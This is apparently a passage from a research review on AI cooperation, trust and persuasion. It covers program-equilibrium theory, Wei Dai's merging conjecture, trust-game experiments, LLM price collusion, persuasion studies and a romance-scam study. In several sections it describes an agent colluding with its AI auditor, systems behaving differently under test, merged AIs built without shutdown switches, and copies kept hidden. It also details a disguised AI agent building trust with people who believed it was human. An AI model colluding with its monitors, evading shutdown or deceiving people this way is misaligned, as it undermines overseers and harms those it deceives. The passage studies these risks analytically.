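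"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" also introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone, and argues that this is sensible. It is less reassuring for people who deal with such programs, because someone who cooperates without being able to read the code is in the same position as the program that PrudentBot exploits.

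FairBot has unlimited time to look for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that only look for proofs up to a set number of characters, and found that their behaviour is hard to guess. A trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is too long. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. A suspicious program defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. When the limits are generous, two trusting programs defect against each other, while two suspicious programs cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, confirmed both results with computer-checked proofs and showed that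 when the two types meet, the suspicious program defects while the trusting one cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues cautioned that these theorems do not yet show that clever machines will cooperate, because they assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations. A real agent could show its partner one program and run another. Today's AI systems are also neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. One way around this lack of readability is to have an LLM write a short, readable program that plays in its place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether LLMs could tell from the code of 239 strategies which ones would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds, and the best model was about 88% accurate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses LLMs as approximate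 interpreters, which judge what a program means instead of proving what it will do. These judgements can be wrong, in which case the guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* notes that full transparency is rare in the real world, so Duclaux and colleagues asked what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which programs can't be read at all. Testing a system from the outside has the same problem, because a system that can distinguish tests from real dealings can behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere. In simulations with eight programs, more transparency generally led to more cooperation.

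Duclaux and colleagues treat that cooperation as collusion, so for them more of it is worse. The AI auditor that Ruth's council bought needs to observe much of what the agent does, but Ruth may want to hide the auditor from the agent. If the auditor and the agent interact only once, hiding the auditor is enough to prevent collusion. The agent cannot reward the auditor for a cover-up it has no way to foresee, so the auditor does better to report. If they interact every week, the agent can learn from past reports, and the repeated-game thresholds apply again.

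### Wei Dai's claim about merging

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested a more drastic way for AI systems to cooperate, which is to merge. Two companies that want to work together can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because each side hides information. If they merge instead, they have to manage employees who have their own interests. AI systems might be able to merge without that problem.

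Suppose one county's agent scores a schedule by how rarely clients see an unfamiliar carer, and the other county's agent scores it by how little the carers drive. A rule that gives every outcome a score is called a utility function. Instead of bargaining every week, the two agents could build a third to maximise an average of their scores, then give it their carers, budgets and records and shut down. Each would only have to check, while building the new agent, that it had the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what an existing agent is running, and that whole societies of AI systems might merge into one.

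Merging is attractive because it replaces enforcement, and many bargains fail because nobody can enforce them. In an example from the debate about Dai's later post, country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side a trillion dollars. Both could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same chance. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from invading anyway, so B would face a 99% chance of conquest and should not agree. Two AI systems that had merged would not have this problem, because neither would still exist as a separate party that could break the agreement.

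In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concluded that merged AI systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also concluded that a system that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large competitive advantage, developers would have a reason to build systems without an off switch. This argument is weaker if people control most of the powerful systems, since they could then insist that any merged system keep the switch.

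### Objections to cheap coordination

A neural network may have no utility function, or none that anyone can find. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted online in 2023, objects that in that case AI systems couldn't merge their goals any more than people could. Reading each other's networks would be like two people trying to build trust by swapping brain scans.

Dai gave two answers in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*. The first is that self-improving systems will probably end up with explicit goals, because these protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in their values, and make coordination easier. The second is that systems without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor together whose values are a compromise. The first answer is a forecast about systems that don't yet exist. Under the second, both systems would still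 have to check the successor's values, which human researchers can't do reliably even for today's networks. If AI systems learned how to do this, people could in principle use the same methods to check them, provided that people had the methods and could trust the results.

Copying can also make a program harder to punish than a person, who has a body that the police can find. A program that breaks an agreement may be able to copy itself elsewhere and carry on under another name. Merging is supposed to make punishment unnecessary, but a system could hand over most of its assets and secretly keep a copy of itself with some money. So besides checking the new system, which Dai considered the easy part, each side must check that the other has kept nothing back, and easy copying makes that harder.

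Finally, AI systems might understand each other poorly. People have similar bodies and mostly familiar motives, whereas AI systems could differ more in their reasoning and goals. This objection does not apply to copies of a single model, which should predict each other well, but good prediction is not enough for cooperation. Two copies working for rival owners may each correctly predict that the other will defect.

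Dai's more general argument, which does not depend on merging, is that designers can try out a much wider range of minds than evolution has, some of those minds will be better at coordinating than people are, and competition will favour them. Competition may also favour minds that enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Defenders of the claim reply that very capable cheats would face very capable detectors, but nobody knows whether cheating or detection would improve faster.

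### Theorems and conjectures

The repeated-game thresholds are theorems that apply equally to people, companies and software. Whether machines are more patient or more often caught defecting is an empirical question. Friedman and Resnick's result is also a theorem, and it puts machines that anyone can copy and rename at a disadvantage. Program equilibrium is the only one of these results that gives software an advantage over every human being, because no person can hand over a complete and accurate copy of their own decision-making. Software's advantage over organisations is smaller because, as Critch and colleagues point out, one company can already read another's bylaws, although the other company's staff may ignore them.

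Dai's claim is a conjecture. It is more plausible for copies of one model, or for agents that act through short readable programs, than for unrelated neural networks. But the danger to oversight does not require full merging or perfect transparency. An agent and its auditor only need to trust each other enough that covering up benefits them more than reporting, and the calculation with 50% detection shows that they can be somewhat less than certain of each other.

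## Laboratory games: how machines cooperate with people and with each other

Researchers have run many experiments to test whether machines are better at cooperating than people, using the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Players win small amounts of real money. The games measure how well a machine wins a person's trust or sustains cooperation, and they nearly always compare the machine with an anonymous stranger.

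### Before chatbots

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games. The best one, S++, quickly learned to cooperate with a copy of itself. With people it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people often failed to cooperate with each other too. The researchers then added a stock of ready-made messages and called the result S#. It is not an LLM, and it works like this:

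1. From the rules of the game, S# computes a set of possible strategies, such as offering a fair split and punishing a partner who takes more.
2. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and drops those that fall short of its current target.
3. Among the rest, it favours strategies that fit what its partner last proposed.
4. It picks one, sends messages that match the plan, and follows it for several rounds.
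5. It moves its target towards what it has just earned and returns to step 2.

If S# has a target of 3 points a round but has been earning 1, it lowers its target and can again use strategies it had dropped.

In the final study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Human pairs and mixed pairs both cooperated about twice as often when players could send messages as when they could not. S# was therefore about as good as an ordinary volunteer at getting a person to cooperate. Two copies of S# did much better than two people because S# usually did what it had said it would and rarely cheated once cooperation had started. Many people broke their word or cheated on a cooperating partner. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if the people had kept their word and continued cooperating as reliably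 as S# did. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise, so friendliness explains little of its success.

Those players did not know whether they were playing with a person or a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, paired people with a person or a bot in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and gave them either true or false information about which it was. This separated the effect of how the bot played from the effect of what people believed about it. Bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but lost this advantage when people were told they were playing with a bot. People remained biased against bots even after experiencing their cooperative play.

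People often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, an effect researchers now call the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding and cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced it.

### ChatGPT as a stand-in

One innocent explanation of the machine penalty is that people see no point in giving money to a program. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) helps to test this, because ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a person who kept the money. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games without feedback between games. About 1,900 made each decision twice, once for the case where their partner decided and once for the case where ChatGPT decided for their partner.

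In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, and neither gains by cheating a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they independently pick the same planet from a list.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
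|---|---|---|
| Trust game: people who trust the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: people who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: people who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Coordination game: people who pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

The gaps are modest but all in the same direction. Reluctance to enrich a machine can't explain them, because a human lost out in both cases. Participants also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT was deciding, and that they found it less trustworthy and cooperative than people.

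Participants' distrust of ChatGPT was partly justified, although they had no way to find that out during the experiment. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so people who defended themselves against it in those games were mistaken. In the trust game, however, it often trusted others but returned little itself.

When participants could not tell whether ChatGPT was involved, they treated their partner as human, even though they expected other people to delegate decisions to it. Other people did so 41% of the time, compared with 38% when the delegation was visible. This gives people who use an AI system a motive not to disclose it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) adds another motive. Participants spent money to destroy the earnings of people who had used an LLM for a task, and they punished heavier use more. They also punished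 self-reported non-use more harshly than actual non-use, so honest non-users gain less than they should from saying they did not use an LLM.

Dvorak and colleagues used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and participants in their experiment could not learn from experience. They warned that repeated interactions might correct people's misconceptions.

### Choosing between a person and a bot

Outside the laboratory, people can usually choose whom to deal with and see the results of their choice. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) included both the choice and the feedback in a trust game for *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. They ran three studies with 975 people in Britain and the United States. Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

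In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. She could send both the same question, and everyone in the trio could read the replies. She then kept her points or gave all 10 to one candidate, who received 30 after the usual tripling. Both candidates had to commit to a return before learning whom she had chosen. At the end of the round she saw both decisions, including what the rejected candidate would have returned. Players were anonymous and no trio formed twice, so a selector could learn about kinds of candidate but not track any individual.

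In the first study, the bots were unlabeled. They returned 19.1 points on average, while human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4, so a selector earned about 9 points by choosing a bot and between 1 and 2 by choosing a person. The bots also kept their promises more reliably. They were easy to spot because their replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for human replies. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Selectors found that candidate in only 63% of rounds, even in the second half of the game. Overall, they chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

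Jiang and colleagues also asked selectors how much they expected each candidate to return, and the answers explain why the bots gained so little. Selectors expected 12.8 points from the humans and 13.7 from the bots. They raised their expectations of both humans and bots after a bot paid generously, and lowered their expectations of both after a person kept most of the money.

The second study put an icon next to each candidate to show whether it was a person or a bot. In the first two rounds, selectors chose people 53% of the time and bots 36%. In the second half of the ten rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. Even in the first two rounds, selectors did not expect bots to return less than people, so they may have favored people early on because they preferred a person to have the money.

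The third study lasted 18 rounds and found the same reversal when icons showed which candidates were bots and which were human. This time, selectors also came to choose bots more often than humans without icons, by 50% to 41% in the second half. But selectors in those groups increasingly kept their points instead of choosing a partner, and they were more likely to do so the more they misjudged the candidates. Disclosure made selectors somewhat less likely to choose bots early on, but later helped them tell good partners from bad ones.

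This is hard to reconcile with Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' finding that participants never got over their bias. One difference is that Jiang's selectors could compare a person's return with a bot's in the same round. Another is that they could easily profit from what they learned by choosing the bot next time.

The bots' success is weak evidence of social skill. They won by giving away 19 of 30 points, which is easy for a program that has no use for points. A human candidate who matched them would have given up nearly 8 points each time someone chose her, and as Jiang and colleagues point out, she could not earn an individual reputation in return. The other human candidates would have shared the benefit. Human candidates in the second study responded to the competition by returning less. The experiment compares GPT-4o with strangers who had no individual reputation to protect, and someone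 like Ben, with a reference from Carla, would have been harder to beat.

The result supports disclosure, because labels brought trust closer to what each kind of candidate deserved. But the labels were informative because all the bots ran on the same model and behaved alike. If the experimenters had instructed one of the five bots to keep everything, it would have benefited from the good reputation of the other four. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in five other leading LLMs given the same instructions, but caution that companies may build agents with quite different aims.

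### Trusting a partner and cheating it anyway

A player in a prisoner's dilemma may defect because she distrusts her partner, or because she is confident that the partner will cooperate and wants the extra money. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite experiments by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people expected machines to cooperate as much as humans would, but cooperated less with the machines and felt less guilty about exploiting them. Part of the machine penalty is therefore exploitation, which can happen even when people trust the machine completely.

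*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,152 students in China who played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, after an exchange of messages. Some played other students, and the rest played agents based on GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to be selfish, cooperative (aiming for the best joint result) or fair (weighing both sides' results but slightly favouring their own). In the main experiment, students knew that these agents were machines.

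The fair agents drew about as much cooperation as human partners did. The selfish agents drew much less, but so did the cooperative ones, even though they consistently kept their promises. Students rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people. When asked how other students would treat a cooperative agent, they were split over whether those students would repay its kindness or take advantage of it.

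Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then cheated, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond to this willingness to stop cooperating, because other people behave the same way. Their evidence is correlational, and the agents differed in more than how often they broke promises. Still, the results are a useful warning about questionnaires, because a machine can score higher than people on perceived trustworthiness and get less cooperation. Generosity helped Jiang's bots because a selector earns most by choosing a generous candidate, whereas a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma earns most by cheating a generous partner.

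Repetition changes this calculation, and conversation might too. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the other experiments used. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Under the formula for permanent punishment, cooperation can last if the chance of continuing is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35. The actual chance was well above that, so two selfish players could easily sustain cooperation if they got it started.

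Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the match raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted before every round with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with GPT-5.2. This gap was of borderline statistical significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three matches. So once people could talk to the machine, there was no sign that they cooperated with it less than with a person. But no human pairs played without chatting, so the experiment can't show whether conversation removed such a penalty or whether there was none to begin with.

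The AI system opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches and rarely cheated first. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always cheated first, and the AI system then punished the human for longer than people do.

People also played differently against GPT-5.2. With a human partner and a chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which Anwar and Georgalos attribute to 40% of participants. Against GPT-5.2 under the same rules, tit-for-tat vanished, and the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the partner did. They attribute that strategy to 40% of participants, compared with 15% when the partner was human. They caution that there was so little cheating that the data cannot cleanly separate people who would never retaliate from those who had no occasion to. If the pattern is real, it did people no harm in this game, but a machine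 that cheated only after a long record of cooperation could exploit it.

### Mixing bots into groups

Experiments on cooperation in groups of more than two have given mixed results. *Human-machine social systems*, a review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), reports that a few hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation across a network of people, especially if each bot deals with different people. The bots help because people wait for someone else to cooperate first, but once people see many cooperators, they become more likely to exploit them. In another experiment, several hidden bots spread widely through the network did not raise cooperation, and groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone.

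One bot in the review did succeed openly. It suggested new connections between cooperative players and encouraged people to drop players who cheated, without having to be anyone's partner. If an AI system or its owner aims to affect a community, advising people on whom to deal with may be more effective than being nice to each of them. However, this evidence comes from one experiment, in which the bot used its influence to benefit the group.

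How many bots would be best? Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, answer this with a mathematical model and computer simulations, in which no human being took part. Each simulated person has k neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a neighbour a benefit b, a cheat gives nothing, and everyone tends to copy neighbours who are doing well. Bots sit at random places in the network and never change their behaviour. One kind rewards cooperators and gives cheats nothing. For this kind, natural selection among strategies favours cooperation once the share of bots exceeds

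(k × c/b − 1)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this is (4/3 − 1)/3, or about 11%. Neutral bots, which have no effect on anyone's earnings, also help, but they need a share of 33%. They separate some cooperators from the cheats who would exploit them. Beyond a certain point, adding bots does harm, because they also separate cooperators from each other and cooperation can no longer spread. In simulations of 800 players, cooperation peaked when bots filled between 40% and 50% of the places.

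The result depends on the model's assumptions. The simulated people do not treat bots differently for being bots, though the machine penalty suggests that real people would. Earnings have only a weak influence on whom the simulated people copy, and the designers chose the bots' behaviour to promote cooperation. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of this type usually treat artificial agents as independent, whereas one company may own many of them and coordinate what they do. A company that supplied 45% of a community's members could use them for many purposes besides promoting cooperation.

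### Machines playing machines

Paired copies of S# cooperated well with each other, but results for LLMs are more mixed, and most of them come from models that developers have since replaced several times.

Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues (2023) in which two agents based on GPT-3.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents cooperated at high rates, but changing the rewards for cooperation or the odds that the game would continue had little effect. Akata and colleagues (2025) similarly found that GPT-4 did not respond to the chance of another round, which strongly affects people. GPT-4 also tended to keep punishing a partner after a single defection. In a long relationship where someone occasionally defects by mistake, this would forfeit much of the benefit of cooperation.

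The repeated-game formulas assume that players weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the later loss, but these models did not. This matters for Ruth's council because hiding the auditor from the agent prevents collusion only if the auditor responds to incentives. A model that cooperates by default might cover for the agent anyway, so the council would have to test the auditor as well as set the right incentives.

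Two studies from 2024 looked at groups of agents. In one, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes had agents decide how much to donate to one another, with each recipient gaining more than the donor gave up. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others, so reputation could matter. The most successful agents in each generation passed their strategies on to the next. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Only the Claude agents made good use of an option to spend resources to punish others. GPT-4o was very generous to people in Jiang's experiments, so good conduct towards human strangers evidently did not guarantee cooperation with copies of itself. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on how the first generation behaved.

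In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues gave groups of LLM agents a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. The stock recovers each month if the agents leave enough fish, but collapses if they take too much. Most models ruined the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did worse when they could not talk to each other, and considerably better when asked to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

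Stronger models may do better at this today, since the weaker ones failed largely because they did not work out the long-term effects of their own fishing. But neither this experiment nor Vallinder and Hughes's included human groups for comparison.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Markets offer a closer comparison with people, but successful cooperation in them is bad for everyone else. Suppose two petrol stations are across the road from each other. They both earn well if they both charge a high price. Either could take the other's customers by charging a little less, but the other would then cut its price too. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means overcharging drivers.

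Many pricing experiments use Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that in simulations, such programs learn to set anti-competitive prices without communicating. In experiments, they often collude more than people do in small markets, and they encourage collusion when they compete against people. Studies of real petrol stations and online shops support these results.

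LLMs need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had LLM agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices, partly because the agents set prices to avoid price wars. A manager could therefore cause collusion by accident, and an inspector who read the instructions would find no order to fix prices.

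In this research, the pricing results come closest to showing machines outperforming groups of people at cooperation. They apply to small markets, and the programs outperformed experimental participants, who are easier to beat than an experienced cartel. Pairs of S# outperformed pairs of people, but that result does not cover larger groups. None of these experiments compared a machine with a professional negotiator or an organisation such as a bank.

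### What players had no chance to do

A participant in Jiang's experiments could earn a bonus of at most £9, and the Chinese students earned 63 yuan on average. People may well be more careful when their savings are at stake. There was also no advantage in building trust first and cheating later, because each round usually offered about as much as the one before. A machine that never cheated over ten rounds therefore gave up only a small gain each time.

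Because the games were anonymous, participants could not ask a friend about their partner, look up its record or complain about it publicly. The games with human players therefore hardly test whether a machine can build a reputation among many people. They also did not compare machines with people who have spent years building a good reputation.

The fixed rules had a similar effect. A selector could give a bot 10 points, but the bot could not then ask for her password, introduce her to a second bot that vouched for it, or offer to manage her points for the rest of the game. No one had the job of watching the bot and stopping it if it misbehaved. An experiment on oversight would need to include such a person and give her a reason to like the machine before she had any reason to switch it off.

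## Conversation experiments: persuasion in minutes, trust over days and weeks

Players in laboratory games could send each other money but had little chance to get to know each other. In conversation experiments, people talk with an AI system for a few minutes, a week or a month. Researchers then check whether they have changed their minds, done what the system asked or grown attached to it. Fundraisers and swindlers also work by talking to people, so these experiments come closer than the games to testing whether machines can win trust and use it.

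### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. They ran four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the AI systems or humans tried to persuade. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work.

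In the first three experiments, a participant rated from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with a British policy proposal. Software then paired her at random with a human persuader or an AI system, without telling her which. The two exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how much more people agreed with the proposal afterwards than the control group did.

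| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts had good reason to try hard, because the best persuader in each of the three skilled groups won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid them for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

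The AI systems' lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random members of the public, which was 3.6 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

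### Trust or quantity of information

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that these differences explained the gap, and they tested this from both sides.

The researchers first tried to make the people more persuasive. Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the system would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote somewhat longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI systems still led them by 4.1 points.

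Some AI systems were then slowed down by having to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. These systems tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

The participants' ratings of their partners suggest why. Slowing the AI systems down lowered ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each, and ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation by 6 or 7 points. Participants also found the slower systems more human-like, but this apparently didn't make the systems more persuasive.

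The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, this number very closely predicted how persuasive they were. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people.

Someone who changes her mind because a stranger has listed 37 facts has probably taken most of them on the stranger's word, so this kind of persuasion does involve trust. But participants do not seem to have trusted the AI systems more than they trusted people. They believed the AI systems' claims about as much as people's, but the AI systems made far more of them. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

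This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The limits changed the length and delay of messages together, so it isn't clear how much each mattered. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim adds a little or a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person.

The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to think a persuader was lying when it made more inaccurate claims. For Ruth, who supervises the county's scheduling agent, this is a bigger problem than charm would be. She can guard against flattery, but a long, detailed explanation of a missed visit looks like what a good supervisor should ask for. The council could limit the agent to 50-word answers, as the experimenters did,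 but it would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and Ruth would get less of the information she needs.

### Donations

The fourth experiment tested whether AI systems could get people to act. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM made by Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

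Canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation did, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. The claim that AI was over three times as effective is based on these increases, so it does not mean that total donations tripled. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can beat experts at getting people to act through conversation. But the conversations were in writing and the sums were very small. The same firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. It is harder to give away £36 of one's own money than a pound that a researcher has just handed over. The canvassers' skills may also depend on being there in person, with a face, a voice and a charity's badge.

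In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among those who answered about policy, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems still led, but by only 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

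All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI systems may not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust. Carla needed only a few sentences to get Ana to hire Ben because Ana had known her for years, while a debater Ana didn't know might not have persuaded her even with 37 facts about carers.

### Inside the scam compounds

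In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds trust with the victim by befriending or courting them over text message for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment platform. Organised gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where traffickers have forced many of the staff to work.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The workers described sending out large numbers of messages and dropping anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then spent weeks following a script to build trust with the rest. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the victim over to a senior specialist, who took the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did only the messaging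 and trust-building.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, translated their own drafts into languages they didn't speak, or had the model make them sound like an upper-class professional. No interviewee described an AI system that ran a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. The main reason insiders gave was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

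The gangs kept the last stage, taking the money, for their best people. Insiders said it requires improvisation and a close reading of the victim's emotions, and that a mistake can waste weeks of work. This is some evidence that LLMs had not yet overtaken expert con artists, since the gangs lose money if they choose the less effective option. But the evidence only covers the period up to 2025, and the gangs may have been slow to change a business that was already profitable.

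### A week of friendship

Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust-building stage. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, but participants believed that both were human.

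A plain chatbot would have given itself away, so the researchers built several disguises around the model:

1. Each morning, the software gave the model a life story, an agenda for the day, summaries of earlier conversations and the last 20 messages.
2. When the participant wrote, the model drafted a reply.
3. The software broke the reply into short bursts, added small typing errors and waited before sending it.
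4. If the participant went quiet, a second model judged whether she had said goodbye or might welcome a message.
5. The agent went offline at night.

The human partners had an agenda and invented lives similar to the agent's, and both kinds of partner opened up gradually. The agent's script had it claim to feel ill on the fourth day to win sympathy, and mention on the fifth that it was helping a friend with an app. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

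Twenty-two people finished the week. On questionnaires, they reported more overall trust in the AI partner than in the human one (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference between the partners, a gap at least this large would turn up in about seven experiments out of a thousand. The gap was clear for emotional trust, measured with statements about confiding in the partner, but less clear for reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076). In Mayer and colleagues' terms, participants saw more benevolence in the AI but not clearly more integrity.

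Participants also sent the AI partner between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One described it as "a very good listener". Some became suspicious, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. For example, when it forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful.

About 46% of participants installed the app that the AI partner recommended, and 18% installed the one that the human partner recommended. With 22 participants, that is roughly 10 people against 4, so the result depends on what one or two people did. Everyone dealt with both partners, so only those who installed exactly one app show which partner was more convincing. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. A split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time if the two partners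 were equally convincing. If one person installed only the human's app, the split is seven to one, and the probability of a split at least that lopsided is about 7%. If nobody installed both apps, the split is ten to four and the probability is about 18%.

A more basic problem is that the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner recommended a productivity app, each with a different cover story. People may simply prefer the productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have settled this.

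The human partners were also lightly trained amateurs, not con artists. They worked at the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motives, so a real gang would probably do better. The researchers write in their summary that an LLM drew more trust and compliance than "human operators", but in their conclusion they write more cautiously that LLMs "may match humans in building emotional trust".

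Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues describe as unrelated to the study. If people who disliked chatting with the AI partner were more likely to drop out for lack of time, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it was. But most participants had degrees and were probably more used to technology than the typical scam victim, which may have made them harder to fool.

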